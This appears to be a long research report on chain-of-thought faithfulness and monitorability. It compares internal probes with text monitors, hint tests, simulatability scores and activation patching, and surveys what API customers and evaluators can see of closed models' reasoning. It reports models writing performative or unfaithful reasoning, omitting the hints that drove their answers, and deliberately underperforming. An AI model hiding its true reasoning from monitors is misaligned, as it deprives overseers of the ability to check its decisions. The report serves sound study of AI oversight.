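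Astra uses looping, which adds computation between one written token and the next, but it still writes out a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors. Kahn's description of the final answer as a looped model's only readable output would apply only to a model that does all its reasoning in loops. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't attribute this to looping. Many of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Companies have a strong incentive to do so because looped models can reportedly match standard ones with 50–90% less computing power.

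The methods for reading an answer would need some changes. A layer inside the loop produces a separate activation on each pass, so an experimenter would have to record all of them and might need a separate probe for each. A correct forced answer would be even weaker evidence that the model had the answer when the trace stopped, because the model can work out more during each token of the suffix.

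Looping also weakens the argument that a long calculation must pass through the text. The argument still holds, but only for longer calculations. On more tasks, the model could therefore have an internal answer before it writes anything, as models did on the easy questions in Boppana and colleagues' study. No published comparison of a probe and a text monitor on a looped model yet shows whether this happens.

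### What developers have shown on their own models

Developers can read the activations of their closed models, and Anthropic has published some results from its own. One, from 2025, is the trigonometry case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a hint. Anthropic's researchers found this with an attribution graph, which maps how internal features influence one another and the next token for a single prompt.

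This is direct evidence that a closed model's text can misrepresent how it reached an answer, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote only a few lines of reasoning, whereas current reasoning models write long traces. Each graph also explains only a single output token for a single prompt. Boppana and colleagues say this kind of analysis scales poorly to very long texts, which is one reason they used probes.

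OpenAI's published work on graded reasoning and on Astra mostly concerns whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. That matters for safety, but a monitor could catch every planned sabotage and still not detect when the model settled on an exam answer. Results about catching misbehaviour therefore can't replace results about when a model settles on an answer, or vice versa.

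### Large open-weight models as stand-ins

Large open-weight reasoning models are the closest substitute for a deployed frontier model that outsiders can study with full internal access. Boppana and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for this reason. Both performed at or near the frontier in mathematics and science when released in 2025.

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b need very different hardware. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes. A single server commonly has eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, or 640 gigabytes in total, so DeepSeek-R1 needs either a second server or processors with more memory. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-120b's parameters in about half a byte each, so the model takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte processor.

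Stored activations add to this, but an experimenter can test all the layers on a small sample and then save activations only from the few that work. By comparison, Li and colleagues needed about 200 processor-hours on four A100 graphics processors for their whole evaluation of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers without such machines can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US-funded service that hosts open-weight models and lets users read and change the models' activations remotely.

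Another limitation is that the models in Boppana and colleagues' study were more than a year old by October 2026. The other studies include newer open-weight models, such as gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, but these are small. Repeating the comparison on a large model from 2026 would be more informative about current systems than another study of a 7B distillation.

A stand-in should also match the deployed model in training and use, as far as outsiders can tell. gpt-oss-120b comes from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, but the two may have been trained differently. As a stand-in for a coding agent, an open model trained extensively on tool use would be a better choice than a larger one trained mainly on exam questions.

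Two open models can give very different results, even when both are good stand-ins for a closed one. On GPQA-Diamond, the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was nearly twenty times as large for gpt-oss-120b as for DeepSeek-R1. Someone who had tested only DeepSeek-R1 would have concluded that performative reasoning almost disappears on hard questions, which was not true of gpt-oss-120b. An estimate for a closed model should therefore draw on several open models, tested on the kind of questions the closed model will face, and its range should be at least as wide as the spread of their results.

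## What outsiders can see and change in a deployed model

Results from an open-weight stand-in can suggest what a deployed model does, but confirming this requires measurements on the deployed model. The full comparison requires reading the reasoning trace, cutting or inserting text in it, getting token probabilities, sampling many responses and reading the activations. Testing whether something found in the activations affects the answer also requires changing them.

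Most outsiders reach a closed model through its API, which lets a developer's program send requests and receive responses. The table below shows what each provider lets customers do, according to its documentation. It draws mainly on OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Thinking*, and Google's *Gemini thinking*. The evaluator column describes a single case, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra. All dates are in 2026 and show when the information was current.

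| Operation | OpenAI customer | Anthropic customer | Google customer | Outside evaluator (AISI) | Holder of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full trace | No, summary on request (22 Nov) | No, summary at most (25 Nov) | No, summary on request (24 June) | Apparently in part (Sept) | Yes |
| Cut or write into the reasoning | No (22 Nov) | No (25 Nov) | No (24 June) | Not reported (Sept) | Yes |
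| Get token probabilities | Only with reasoning off (25 Nov) | No thinking setting returns them (25 Nov) | Not for Gemini 3 models (26 Aug) | Not reported (Sept) | Yes |
| Sample many times | Yes, at fixed settings (25 Nov) | Yes, at fixed settings (25 Nov) | Yes (24 June) | Yes (Sept) | Yes |
| Read activations | Not offered (22 Nov) | Not offered (25 Nov) | Not offered (24 June) | Not reported (Sept) | Yes |
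| Change activations | Not offered (22 Nov) | Not offered (25 Nov) | Not offered (24 June) | Not reported (Sept) | Yes |

"Not reported" means that press coverage of AISI's tests doesn't mention the operation, though AISI may still have had access to it. The last column has no dates because a developer can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded. The Google entries are the oldest and cover no model later than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

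### A summary in place of the trace

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't show customers the original reasoning. Anthropic states that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes a summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it. On every model newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the API returns an empty field unless the customer requests the summary. OpenAI also supplies summaries only on request, and may require an organisation to complete verification first. Google's API returns only the final output unless the customer turns summaries on.

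Agent Studio, a web tool for trying out prompts, probably shows users only a summary of the model's thinking. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says users can view the "full thinking process" there, but further down it describes the tool as showing a "summarized thought process", which matches how Google describes its API.

Customers can't get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the reply. Several recent Claude models may refuse such a request, and Anthropic has a separate refusal category for it, "reasoning_extraction". Even if a model complied, it would write a new account of its reasoning, which might differ from the original.

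Outsiders can't make the comparison without the reasoning trace, because a text monitor would have no input and there would be no steps at which to score whether the text has disclosed the answer.

Using the summary instead of the trace adds the question of whether the summary matches the trace to the original question of whether the trace matches the internal answer state. If the summary doesn't match the internal state, the trace could be unfaithful to that state, or the summary could be unfaithful to the trace.

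In the invented six-step trace used earlier, the model's internal answer settles on 72 at step 3, but the model doesn't write 72 until step 5. A summary could hide this two-step delay by opening with the result, or exaggerate it by mentioning 72 only in the last line. Summarizing would distort the "New World Order" trace even more. DeepSeek-R1 went through the four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. A summarizer could reasonably reduce this to "compared the options and chose B", which would be a fair summary of the content but would omit the hesitant text that made the trace performative.

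An example in OpenAI's guide shows how hard it is to infer a model's original reasoning from a summary. The user asks for the capital of France. The summary, written in the first person, names Paris in its first sentence and then mentions adding "just a hint of that charm" to the answer, but the actual answer is one plain sentence. A reader can't tell whether the idea of adding charm was in the original reasoning or came from the summarizer. A reader also can't tell whether the original reasoning named Paris straight away.

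Customers also can't tell exactly where in the trace a summarized step occurred, because halfway through a summary isn't necessarily halfway through the trace. OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens a model used, so a customer can know that a trace was 3,000 tokens long but not what was at token 1,500. Anthropic can stream a summary while the model is still thinking, so the arrival times might give a rough order of events. But the summary lags behind the trace because the summarizer needs some text to work from, and customers don't know by how much.

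Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but gives no figure with this claim. A provider could check it fairly easily, since it has both texts. It could run the same text monitor on each trace and its summary, then report how often the monitor finds the answer at about the same relative point in both. Frequent agreement would make summaries more useful for estimating averages over many questions, though any one summary could still be misleading.

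An empty summary is ambiguous too. According to Google, it can mean that the request was too simple to need much reasoning, that the customer had turned summaries off, or that the thought wasn't text but, for example, an image. Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons and returns it only in encrypted form. If the token count shows several thousand reasoning tokens but the response has no summary, the model very probably wrote something that the customer couldn't see.

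Missing summaries have also been a reliability problem. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers complained that an older OpenAI model often left out summaries they had requested. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff called the behaviour "known and expected" for certain requests, particularly those that included tools.

### Cutting the reasoning and starting the answer

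Forced answering requires the experimenter to put part of a trace back into the model as its own reasoning. The providers let customers put reasoning back, but only if it is unmodified.

A model working on a long task often needs its earlier reasoning in a later request. The API therefore returns that reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message. The provider's server decrypts it and includes the original text in the model's input. Customers can store and return the encrypted reasoning, but they can't read or shorten it.

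Anthropic limits changes to a model's thinking in several ways. When it returns an empty thinking field, its server ignores any text the customer puts there. Customers can't edit, reorder or partly remove the thinking in the model's latest message. On the newest models, changing an earlier message can also cause the API to reject the request, because the encrypted reasoning no longer matches the conversation. OpenAI takes a similar approach from GPT-6.2 onwards, but its API drops the reasoning and still processes the request. Google tells customers who manage the conversation themselves to return thought blocks exactly as they received them, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* adds that the check is stricter for Gemini 3 models than for earlier ones.

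Forced answering also requires writing the start of the answer for the model, which developers call prefilling. Anthropic's API rejects prefilling on Claude 4.6 and all later models, whether or not the model is thinking. Older Claude models accept it only when thinking is off, so it can't be used to study their thinking traces.

A customer can cut off a model's reasoning by setting a low token limit, but this doesn't make the model give an answer. OpenAI warns that a response may reach the limit before the model writes anything visible, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. Asking for the answer in a new message doesn't solve this, because the model can reason again before it replies.

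Corruption experiments are impossible too, since nobody can plant an error in a passage they can neither read nor edit.

Customers can still make some coarser changes. OpenAI lets them choose, on some models, whether the model receives its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. Anthropic lets them leave out the thinking from earlier turns when no tools are involved. A customer could compare the model's next reply with and without the earlier reasoning to learn whether the reply depends on it. However, this method removes a whole turn's reasoning at a time, so it can't locate a commitment point within a trace.

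The simplest baseline is the model's answer without any reasoning, but customers can't switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. So outsiders can't directly check whether several of the most capable models would have given the same answer without reasoning. Customers can switch reasoning off on some other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5, though not at Opus 5's two highest effort levels. Claude can skip its thinking on a simple request, but customers can't require Opus 5.5 to do so.

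### Token probabilities and repeated samples

Developers usually receive token probabilities as logarithms, called logprobs. OpenAI tells developers who use its GPT-6 models to remove requests for logprobs unless they have turned reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return logprobs. A developer using GPT-6.1 Terra could turn reasoning off and obtain the probability of an answer, but could not obtain that probability after the model had reasoned for a while.

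Google offered more for a time. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and said the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, from no later than April 2026, users reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail with a message that the model did not support logprobs. By August, J_Kvt had asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision. A reply said it was "WAI", or working as intended, and that Google no longer returns logprobs for its 3.X models. The reply doesn't give a reason or show its author's role at Google, but it is consistent with the error message.

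A method that depended on Gemini's logprobs would have worked on the newest models at the start of 2026 but stopped working within months. Nobody could then have repeated the measurements, whereas a researcher who had used gpt-oss-120b could still repeat theirs.

Repeated sampling seems to offer a way to estimate the missing probabilities. If a model gives answer B in 50 of 100 attempts, its estimated probability of answering B is 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

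But each attempt produces a new trace, so the 50% describes how the model's answers vary over many complete traces, whereas pᵢ is the model's confidence at sentence i of one particular trace. A model's answers could be split evenly across traces even if it becomes confident in one answer early in every trace, and repeated sampling would show only the split. To estimate pᵢ by sampling, the experimenter would have to restart the model many times from the same unfinished trace, which again requires writing into the reasoning.

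Customers also have little control over how the model samples. In forced answering, Scalena and colleagues had the model always take the most probable token, so that chance played no part. Anthropic rejects any change from the default sampling settings on its recent models. From the API version dated 21 October 2026, it rejects any request that includes these settings, on every model. OpenAI doesn't support them on GPT-6 models while reasoning is on. The same question can therefore get different answers on different attempts, so a customer comparing two prompts has to run each one enough times to tell a real difference from chance variation. The customer pays for the full reasoning on every attempt, including the part they never see.

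### No activations, no internal answer state

The providers' guides to these models describe no way to read or change activations. Google calls the encrypted block an "encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state", which might suggest activations. Customers can't decrypt the block, so they can't use it as input for a probe, whatever it contains.

Without activations, an outsider can't read the internal answer state at all, or test a reading by steering.

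Even without access to activations, an evaluator who could read and truncate raw traces could compare forced answers with a text monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues got similar results when they used a probe instead of forced answers. A provider that considers activations too sensitive to share could therefore still permit a useful test, though it would have the known limits of forced answering.

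### What an outside evaluator received

An evaluator who works under an agreement with the developer can get more access than a customer, but there is little public information about what evaluators receive. The best available example is AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, which The Stack reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI included AISI's review in the model card, the document it published about Astra's capabilities and risks. According to the passage that The Stack quotes, the API did not consistently provide reasoning summaries during AISI's tests, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. So for at least some of its work, AISI relied on the same summaries as an ordinary customer.

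The missing summaries might not be random, either. The forum thread about o3 suggests that OpenAI's summaries have failed more often when a model uses tools, and a simulated cyberattack presumably involves a lot of tool use. If the steps with missing summaries differ from the others, the remaining fifth gives a distorted picture of the attempt. Outside readers also need the text most on long tasks with tools, because those tasks have no single answer to check at the end.

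AISI seems to have had some access to the original reasoning as well. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote that the review had found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". AISI probably couldn't have reached that conclusion from summaries alone. But it's unclear from his remark how many traces AISI saw, which tasks they came from, or whether AISI could run its own tests on them. The Stack mentions no access to activations.

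Raw traces might not have been enough anyway. The model card reports that Astra writes shorter reasoning than earlier models and more often produces an empty or nearly empty trace. Narayan adds that it can solve much harder problems without showing its reasoning. When the trace is empty, there is no text to compare with the internal reading, and activations would then be the only record of how the model computed its answer. As written reasoning gets shorter, evaluators learn less from the full trace and have more need for access to activations.

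A developer could run an evaluator's code on its own machines and share only the probe's probabilities and the traces, without handing over the activations. The evaluator would have to trust that the developer had run the code as written, but could test this with some of the controls described earlier, such as shuffled labels and planted answers. Any published evaluation should state which types of access listed in the table the evaluator had, because a finding that a model's reasoning "looked consistent" means something different if the evaluator read summaries rather than traces.

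### Why providers withhold reasoning

The clearest reason for hiding a model's raw reasoning is to prevent copying. OpenAI describes its rules for removing encrypted reasoning as "safeguards against distillation", which means training one model on another's output. DeepSeek used its large R1 model to make its small ones this way, and a competitor with enough raw traces from a closed model could do the same.

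Concern about copying may also explain why the rules cover reasoning that customers can't read. OpenAI removes this reasoning when a customer moves the conversation to a less capable model or to another organisation. A weaker model might be easier to trick into repeating the hidden text, but this is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't explain the mechanism. Token probabilities are also useful for copying, because they show the probability the model assigned to each alternative as well as the word it chose. Google has not said whether this is why it withdrew them.

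Another reason is safety. OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, that it shows reasoning only in summarized form "for safety". Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. Neither passage explains further. One possible danger is that a model might refuse to give harmful details in its answer after working through them in its reasoning, where anyone who could read the reasoning would still see them. "Misuse" could also include copying.

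OpenAI doesn't apply this policy to all its models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host its open-weight models should return the raw reasoning, but says that OpenAI's own hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being". The two approaches may be consistent, because the gpt-oss models are less capable than GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI has already released their weights, so there is less to copy and probably less to misuse. The difference suggests that OpenAI weighs the risk model by model and doesn't regard raw reasoning as unsafe in itself.

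Another good argument for hiding raw reasoning from customers is that it makes it easier for the developer to avoid training on that reasoning. If customers could read every trace, some would complain about rude, confused or embarrassing passages, and the developer would come under pressure to train them away, with the risks that grading the reasoning brings.

Speed is a lesser reason, and it applies only to leaving out the summary. A response starts to appear sooner if the server doesn't send the thinking first. Customers can turn the summary back on, so speed doesn't explain why they can't have the original thinking.

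These reasons apply much more strongly to customers than to evaluators. A provider has too many customers to vet them all, and one could be a competitor. An evaluator signs an agreement, can work on the provider's own machines, and needs a limited number of traces (a few thousand in Boppana and colleagues' study). The argument about training pressure is even a reason to give evaluators access, because somebody outside the company should be able to check the reasoning that customers don't see.

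There is also no technical obstacle to showing the full text, which exists and which Anthropic has been willing to share by arrangement. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still returned its full thinking. Anthropic also invited customers who "in rare cases" needed the full thinking of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. By November, Anthropic's table of models no longer included Sonnet 3.7.

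Providers could reasonably argue that, for many purposes, black-box testing, in which an evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, is enough to find the behaviour that matters. It can reveal, for example, that a model attacks computers it was told to leave alone. But it can't show when a model settled on an answer, because a model that decided at once and a model that decided at the end can produce the same reply. Showing that the model in Anthropic's trigonometry case had worked backwards from the hint also required an analysis of its internals.

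### What the EU requires

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report on their models. The main requirement, described in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), is to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body responsible, by the time a model goes on the market. The report covers the developer's evaluations, its measures to reduce risk and any reports from external evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can judge the work. OpenAI has signed the full code.

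The Model Report overlaps only partly with Korbak and colleagues' 2025 proposal for reporting monitorability, though TNW presents it as the European form of that proposal. In TNW's description, a Model Report covers any relevant evaluations, so it would include monitorability if the developer had evaluated it. Korbak and colleagues also wanted the results published, whereas the Model Report goes to a regulator.

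The five samples would do little to help the AI Office compare a model's written reasoning with its internal answer. They could show what kind of questions a developer asked and how it scored the responses. If they included the written reasoning, an official could also look for hesitant text. But TNW mentions only inputs and outputs, not activations, and five examples would be far too few to train a probe or to tell whether a pattern in one trace was typical of the model. For evidence of the internal answer, the AI Office would have to rely on measurements by the developer or by an external evaluator with much deeper access than a customer has.

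## What can be tested without internal access

An outsider who sees only a model's answers and summaries of its reasoning can still change a question, ask it again and compare the replies. This can show whether an answer depends on a hint, on the written reasoning or on chance, but it is much harder to show when the model settled on its answer.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the experimenter asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice. The second time, the prompt includes a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the experimenter checks whether it acknowledges the hint in its written reasoning. The score is the share of these switches where it does.

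Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures are out of date. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models, some from late 2025 and early 2026, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The five kinds that add text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

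DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, nearly double the earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and changes to the model. Chua and Evans had earlier found a rate of 59% with another version of the test.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on the judge. Young also scored the traces with a keyword search, using a panel of three language models for unclear cases. On hints that cited a professor, this method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of switches, while Claude found one in 53.9%. The keyword search counts a trace that mentions the professor even if the trace doesn't treat the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

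For a closed model, the experimenter usually has to rely on the final answer or a reasoning summary. A rougher keyword count in Young's study shows how much this can hide. Models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 28.6%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, which may have given them little reason to explain their choice.

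Some switches also happen by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, give an example with four options. Without a hint, the model guesses, so it picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

The hint caused 0.80 of that 0.85, or about 94% of the hinted answers. But an experimenter who knows only the two rates can only be sure that it caused at least 0.60, the difference between them, or about 71% of the hinted answers. Nobody can tell which individual answers were guesses, and a trace that omits the hint may be truthful if the model was guessing.

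A low score is good evidence that the text leaves out a cause of the answer, but little evidence about when the model settled on that answer. The model might choose C as soon as it reads the professor's opinion, or it might work through the question and choose C only at the end. Either way, its written reasoning might or might not mention the professor.

### Comparing answers with and without reasoning

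The most direct substitute for a probe at the start of a trace is to turn the reasoning off. The experimenter asks the same questions with reasoning on and off, requires an immediate answer when it is off, and counts how often the answers match.

Suppose a model gives the same answer in both modes on 88 of 100 questions. It is tempting to conclude that it had settled those 88 answers before it wrote anything. But two invented models show that the count fits very different internal states:

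| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both modes | 88 | 88 |
| Of these, final answer already settled when reasoning began | 84 | 25 |
| Of these, final answer worked out during the reasoning | 4 | 63 |

An outsider can see only the first row. One question might be 17 × 24. Both models answer 408 with reasoning off, and with reasoning on both write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. Model A had 408 before it wrote the first line. Model B had prepared only the first line and calculated the product as it wrote, although it could have produced 408 at once if asked to. The answers agree across the two modes because both methods reach the one correct answer.

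Something like Model B is plausible, because Xu and colleagues' early probes were less accurate on almost every task than the same model's direct answers. A model that can answer immediately may therefore not have the answer ready when it starts to reason.

High accuracy alone can also produce a high count of questions that both modes get right. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 questions right without reasoning and 96 with it. If the two results were independent, both modes would be right on about 0.90 × 0.96 = 86% of the questions, or 86 of the 100. The observed 88 is barely higher. Asking harder questions helps, because when a model is often wrong, two independent attempts are less likely to agree.

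The 12 differing answers may be more informative, but only after the experimenter checks whether they differ by chance. To do this, the experimenter can ask all 100 questions twice with reasoning on. If those two runs also agree on only 88 answers, the differences between modes are no larger than the model's ordinary variation. If they agree on 98, reasoning probably changed about ten of the answers.

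If a model can rarely solve a certain kind of problem without written reasoning, it is unlikely to have the right answer at the start of a trace, though it may have a wrong one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15–40 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on many of the 37 benchmarks. AISI obtained a similar figure, 30 minutes, on mathematics alone. According to OpenAI, AISI's tests suggest a roughly tenfold increase over earlier models. Astra can therefore answer many more questions without writing, but this doesn't show how often it already has an answer before it writes when it is reasoning normally.

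If customers can't turn reasoning off, they can compare low reasoning effort with high. That is a weaker test, because even a short trace may contain the step that decides the answer. The reported number of reasoning tokens helps a little, because a run that used almost none is close to a run without reasoning. But the model determines how much it writes, so these runs will tend to come from questions that are easy for it.

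### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling measures how much of a result is due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that identical inputs can produce different answers and explanations, and argues that a single run shouldn't count as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

Running the same question repeatedly can also provide some evidence about when the answer is fixed. The model's activations at the end of the question are the same in every run, apart from small numerical differences. If 30 runs end with 16 answers of B and 14 of C, the question alone did not fix the answer, and something the model sampled afterwards made the difference. This could have been a decisive step in the reasoning, an early sentence that made one option more likely, or only the random choice of the final letter.

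If all 30 runs end in B, the result is harder to interpret. The answer may have been fixed before the reasoning began, or each run may have reached the correct answer through its own reasoning. Thirty identical answers also don't prove that the model always answers B. A model that gave another answer 9% of the time would still answer B every time in about one of every 17 sets of 30 runs.

Sampling also makes hint tests more reliable. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters sample each question 30 times with the hint or other change and 30 times without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates of the target behaviour:

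effect = rate with the change − rate without it

About half of the questions where the hint did nothing will still show a positive difference by chance, so keeping every question with a positive estimate would include many of them. Keeping only questions with large estimates would tend to select those where chance exaggerated the effect.

Guan and colleagues avoid this by using 60% of the samples, or 18 per condition, to decide whether a question qualifies, and the other 12 per condition to measure the result. A question qualifies if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. For example, if the model chooses the hinted option in 5 of 18 runs without the hint and 12 of 18 with it, the effect is 0.39. The standard error is about 0.15, so the cutoff is 0.30 and the question qualifies. It would not qualify if the model chose the hinted option in only 8 of the 18 runs with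 the hint.

The correction changed one of OpenAI's own conclusions. An evaluation had seemed to show a monitor getting worse at detecting deliberate underperformance during a training run. But the model had mostly been getting questions wrong by accident, so the new filter left too few questions with a real effect for the later results to be worth reporting.

### Predicting behaviour from explanations

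Hint tests work only if hints change models' answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect this to happen less as models improve, which would leave such tests with little to measure. The models in Young's study still switched to the hinted option in 20–45% of hinted runs on average. Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. If an explanation describes how the model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

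They start with a description of, say, a heart patient. The model gives a diagnosis and an explanation. The experimenters then choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two recorded features, such as age and type of chest pain. A second language model, the predictor, guesses what the first will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

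NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions with five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with an average NSG between 11% and 37%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because models sometimes change their answers at random. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, while a perfect predictor could have reached 77.8%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

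Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men, when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the four men.

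An explanation might help only because it is sensible, whether or not it describes the model's own process. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. NSG fell most for the GPT-5 models, from 35.9% to 31.7%. Self-explanations therefore contain some information that an outside model lacks, but the replacement explanations kept 88–95% of the benefit.

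This method needs only ordinary questions and replies, so it is one of the few that work fully on closed models. But it provides no evidence about when an answer settled. An explanation that correctly names age as the deciding factor is equally useful whether the model wrote it before or after its diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses a similar test with human participants as well as language models, and includes justifications written after the answer. Such a justification could score well even though it can't have contributed to the answer.

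### Editing a step in the text and in the activations

It is hard to know how far an outside test misjudges what happens inside a model without also running an inside test on the same items. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran both tests on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. The outside test edits the text of a reasoning step, much as Lanham and colleagues did when they planted mistakes. The inside test changes the activations at that step and leaves the text unchanged.

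Each question requires a chain of lookups among made-up names, so the model can't recall the answer from training. A prompt might state that the keeper of Dax is Grunkum and the rival of Grunkum is Felp, along with irrelevant facts, then ask for the rival of the keeper of Dax. The model has to write each intermediate name as a numbered step before it answers. There were 50 questions at each length from two to six lookups, 250 in all.

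For each step, the experimenters prepared a second version of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step leads to a different name. In the example, the keeper of Dax might become Blim, whose rival is Torv. The original prompt also contains the facts needed to continue from Blim. If the model uses its written step, changing Grunkum to Blim should make it answer Torv. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane call this criterion flip-to-target. It is strict because an intervention that merely confuses the model will rarely produce the predicted name.

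In the text test, they replaced Grunkum with Blim in the model's reasoning, deleted everything after that word and let the model continue. In the activation test, they ran the changed prompt and recorded the activations where the model wrote Blim. They then reran the original prompt and inserted those activations, at one layer, where the model had written Grunkum, leaving the word itself unchanged in the text.

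They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in the required format, 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. These are the shares of interventions that produced the predicted answer:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text edited | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Activations changed | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Difference on matched items | 11.4 points | 9.9 points |

For Qwen3-4B, 111 interventions worked only in the text test and 14 only in the activation test, so chance can't explain the difference. The gap between the tests was 20.2 points on questions with two lookups and 6.6 points on questions with six. In the smaller model, the activation result fell from 68.4% at two lookups to 29.7% at six, while the text result stayed 9 to 19 points higher. The larger model's activation result stayed between 75% and 79% for every number of lookups.

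The controls for Qwen3-4B support the activation test. Inserting the same activations at a random position produced the predicted answer in about 11% of cases, and inserting them after the model had answered never did. Changing the activations of the original fact in the prompt worked 83% of the time, which the experimenters treat as their method's upper limit.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps, and they recommend treating its scores as upper limits. This is sensible, but overstatement may not explain the whole 11.4-point gap. The text test's 88.2% exceeds the activation test's 83% ceiling, so some of the gap probably comes from activation changes that did not take full effect. Editing a word changes it at every layer, whereas the activation test changes one layer and leaves the original name in the text for the model to read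 again. The activation test also had to cut some activations short when the two names had different numbers of tokens.

The 111 cases matter most to someone looking for early answers. In some of them, the model may already have worked out the next name or the final answer and stored it elsewhere, then dropped it when the visible text contradicted it. A text edit would make such an answer look dependent on the edited step, even though the model had settled on a different one earlier.

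The task makes early answers less likely than general-knowledge questions do, because each lookup depends on the one before. The size of the gap might be quite different for a large reasoning model writing freely, but customers of closed models can't measure it.

### What monitorability evaluations measure

OpenAI uses a different approach for its own models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour from what it can observe. The property might be whether the model cheated on a programming task or used a hint. Its set of 13 evaluations covers three situations:

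- **Intervention:** the experimenters change something, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect its influence.
- **Process:** the problem has only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find evidence of one of them when the model answers correctly.
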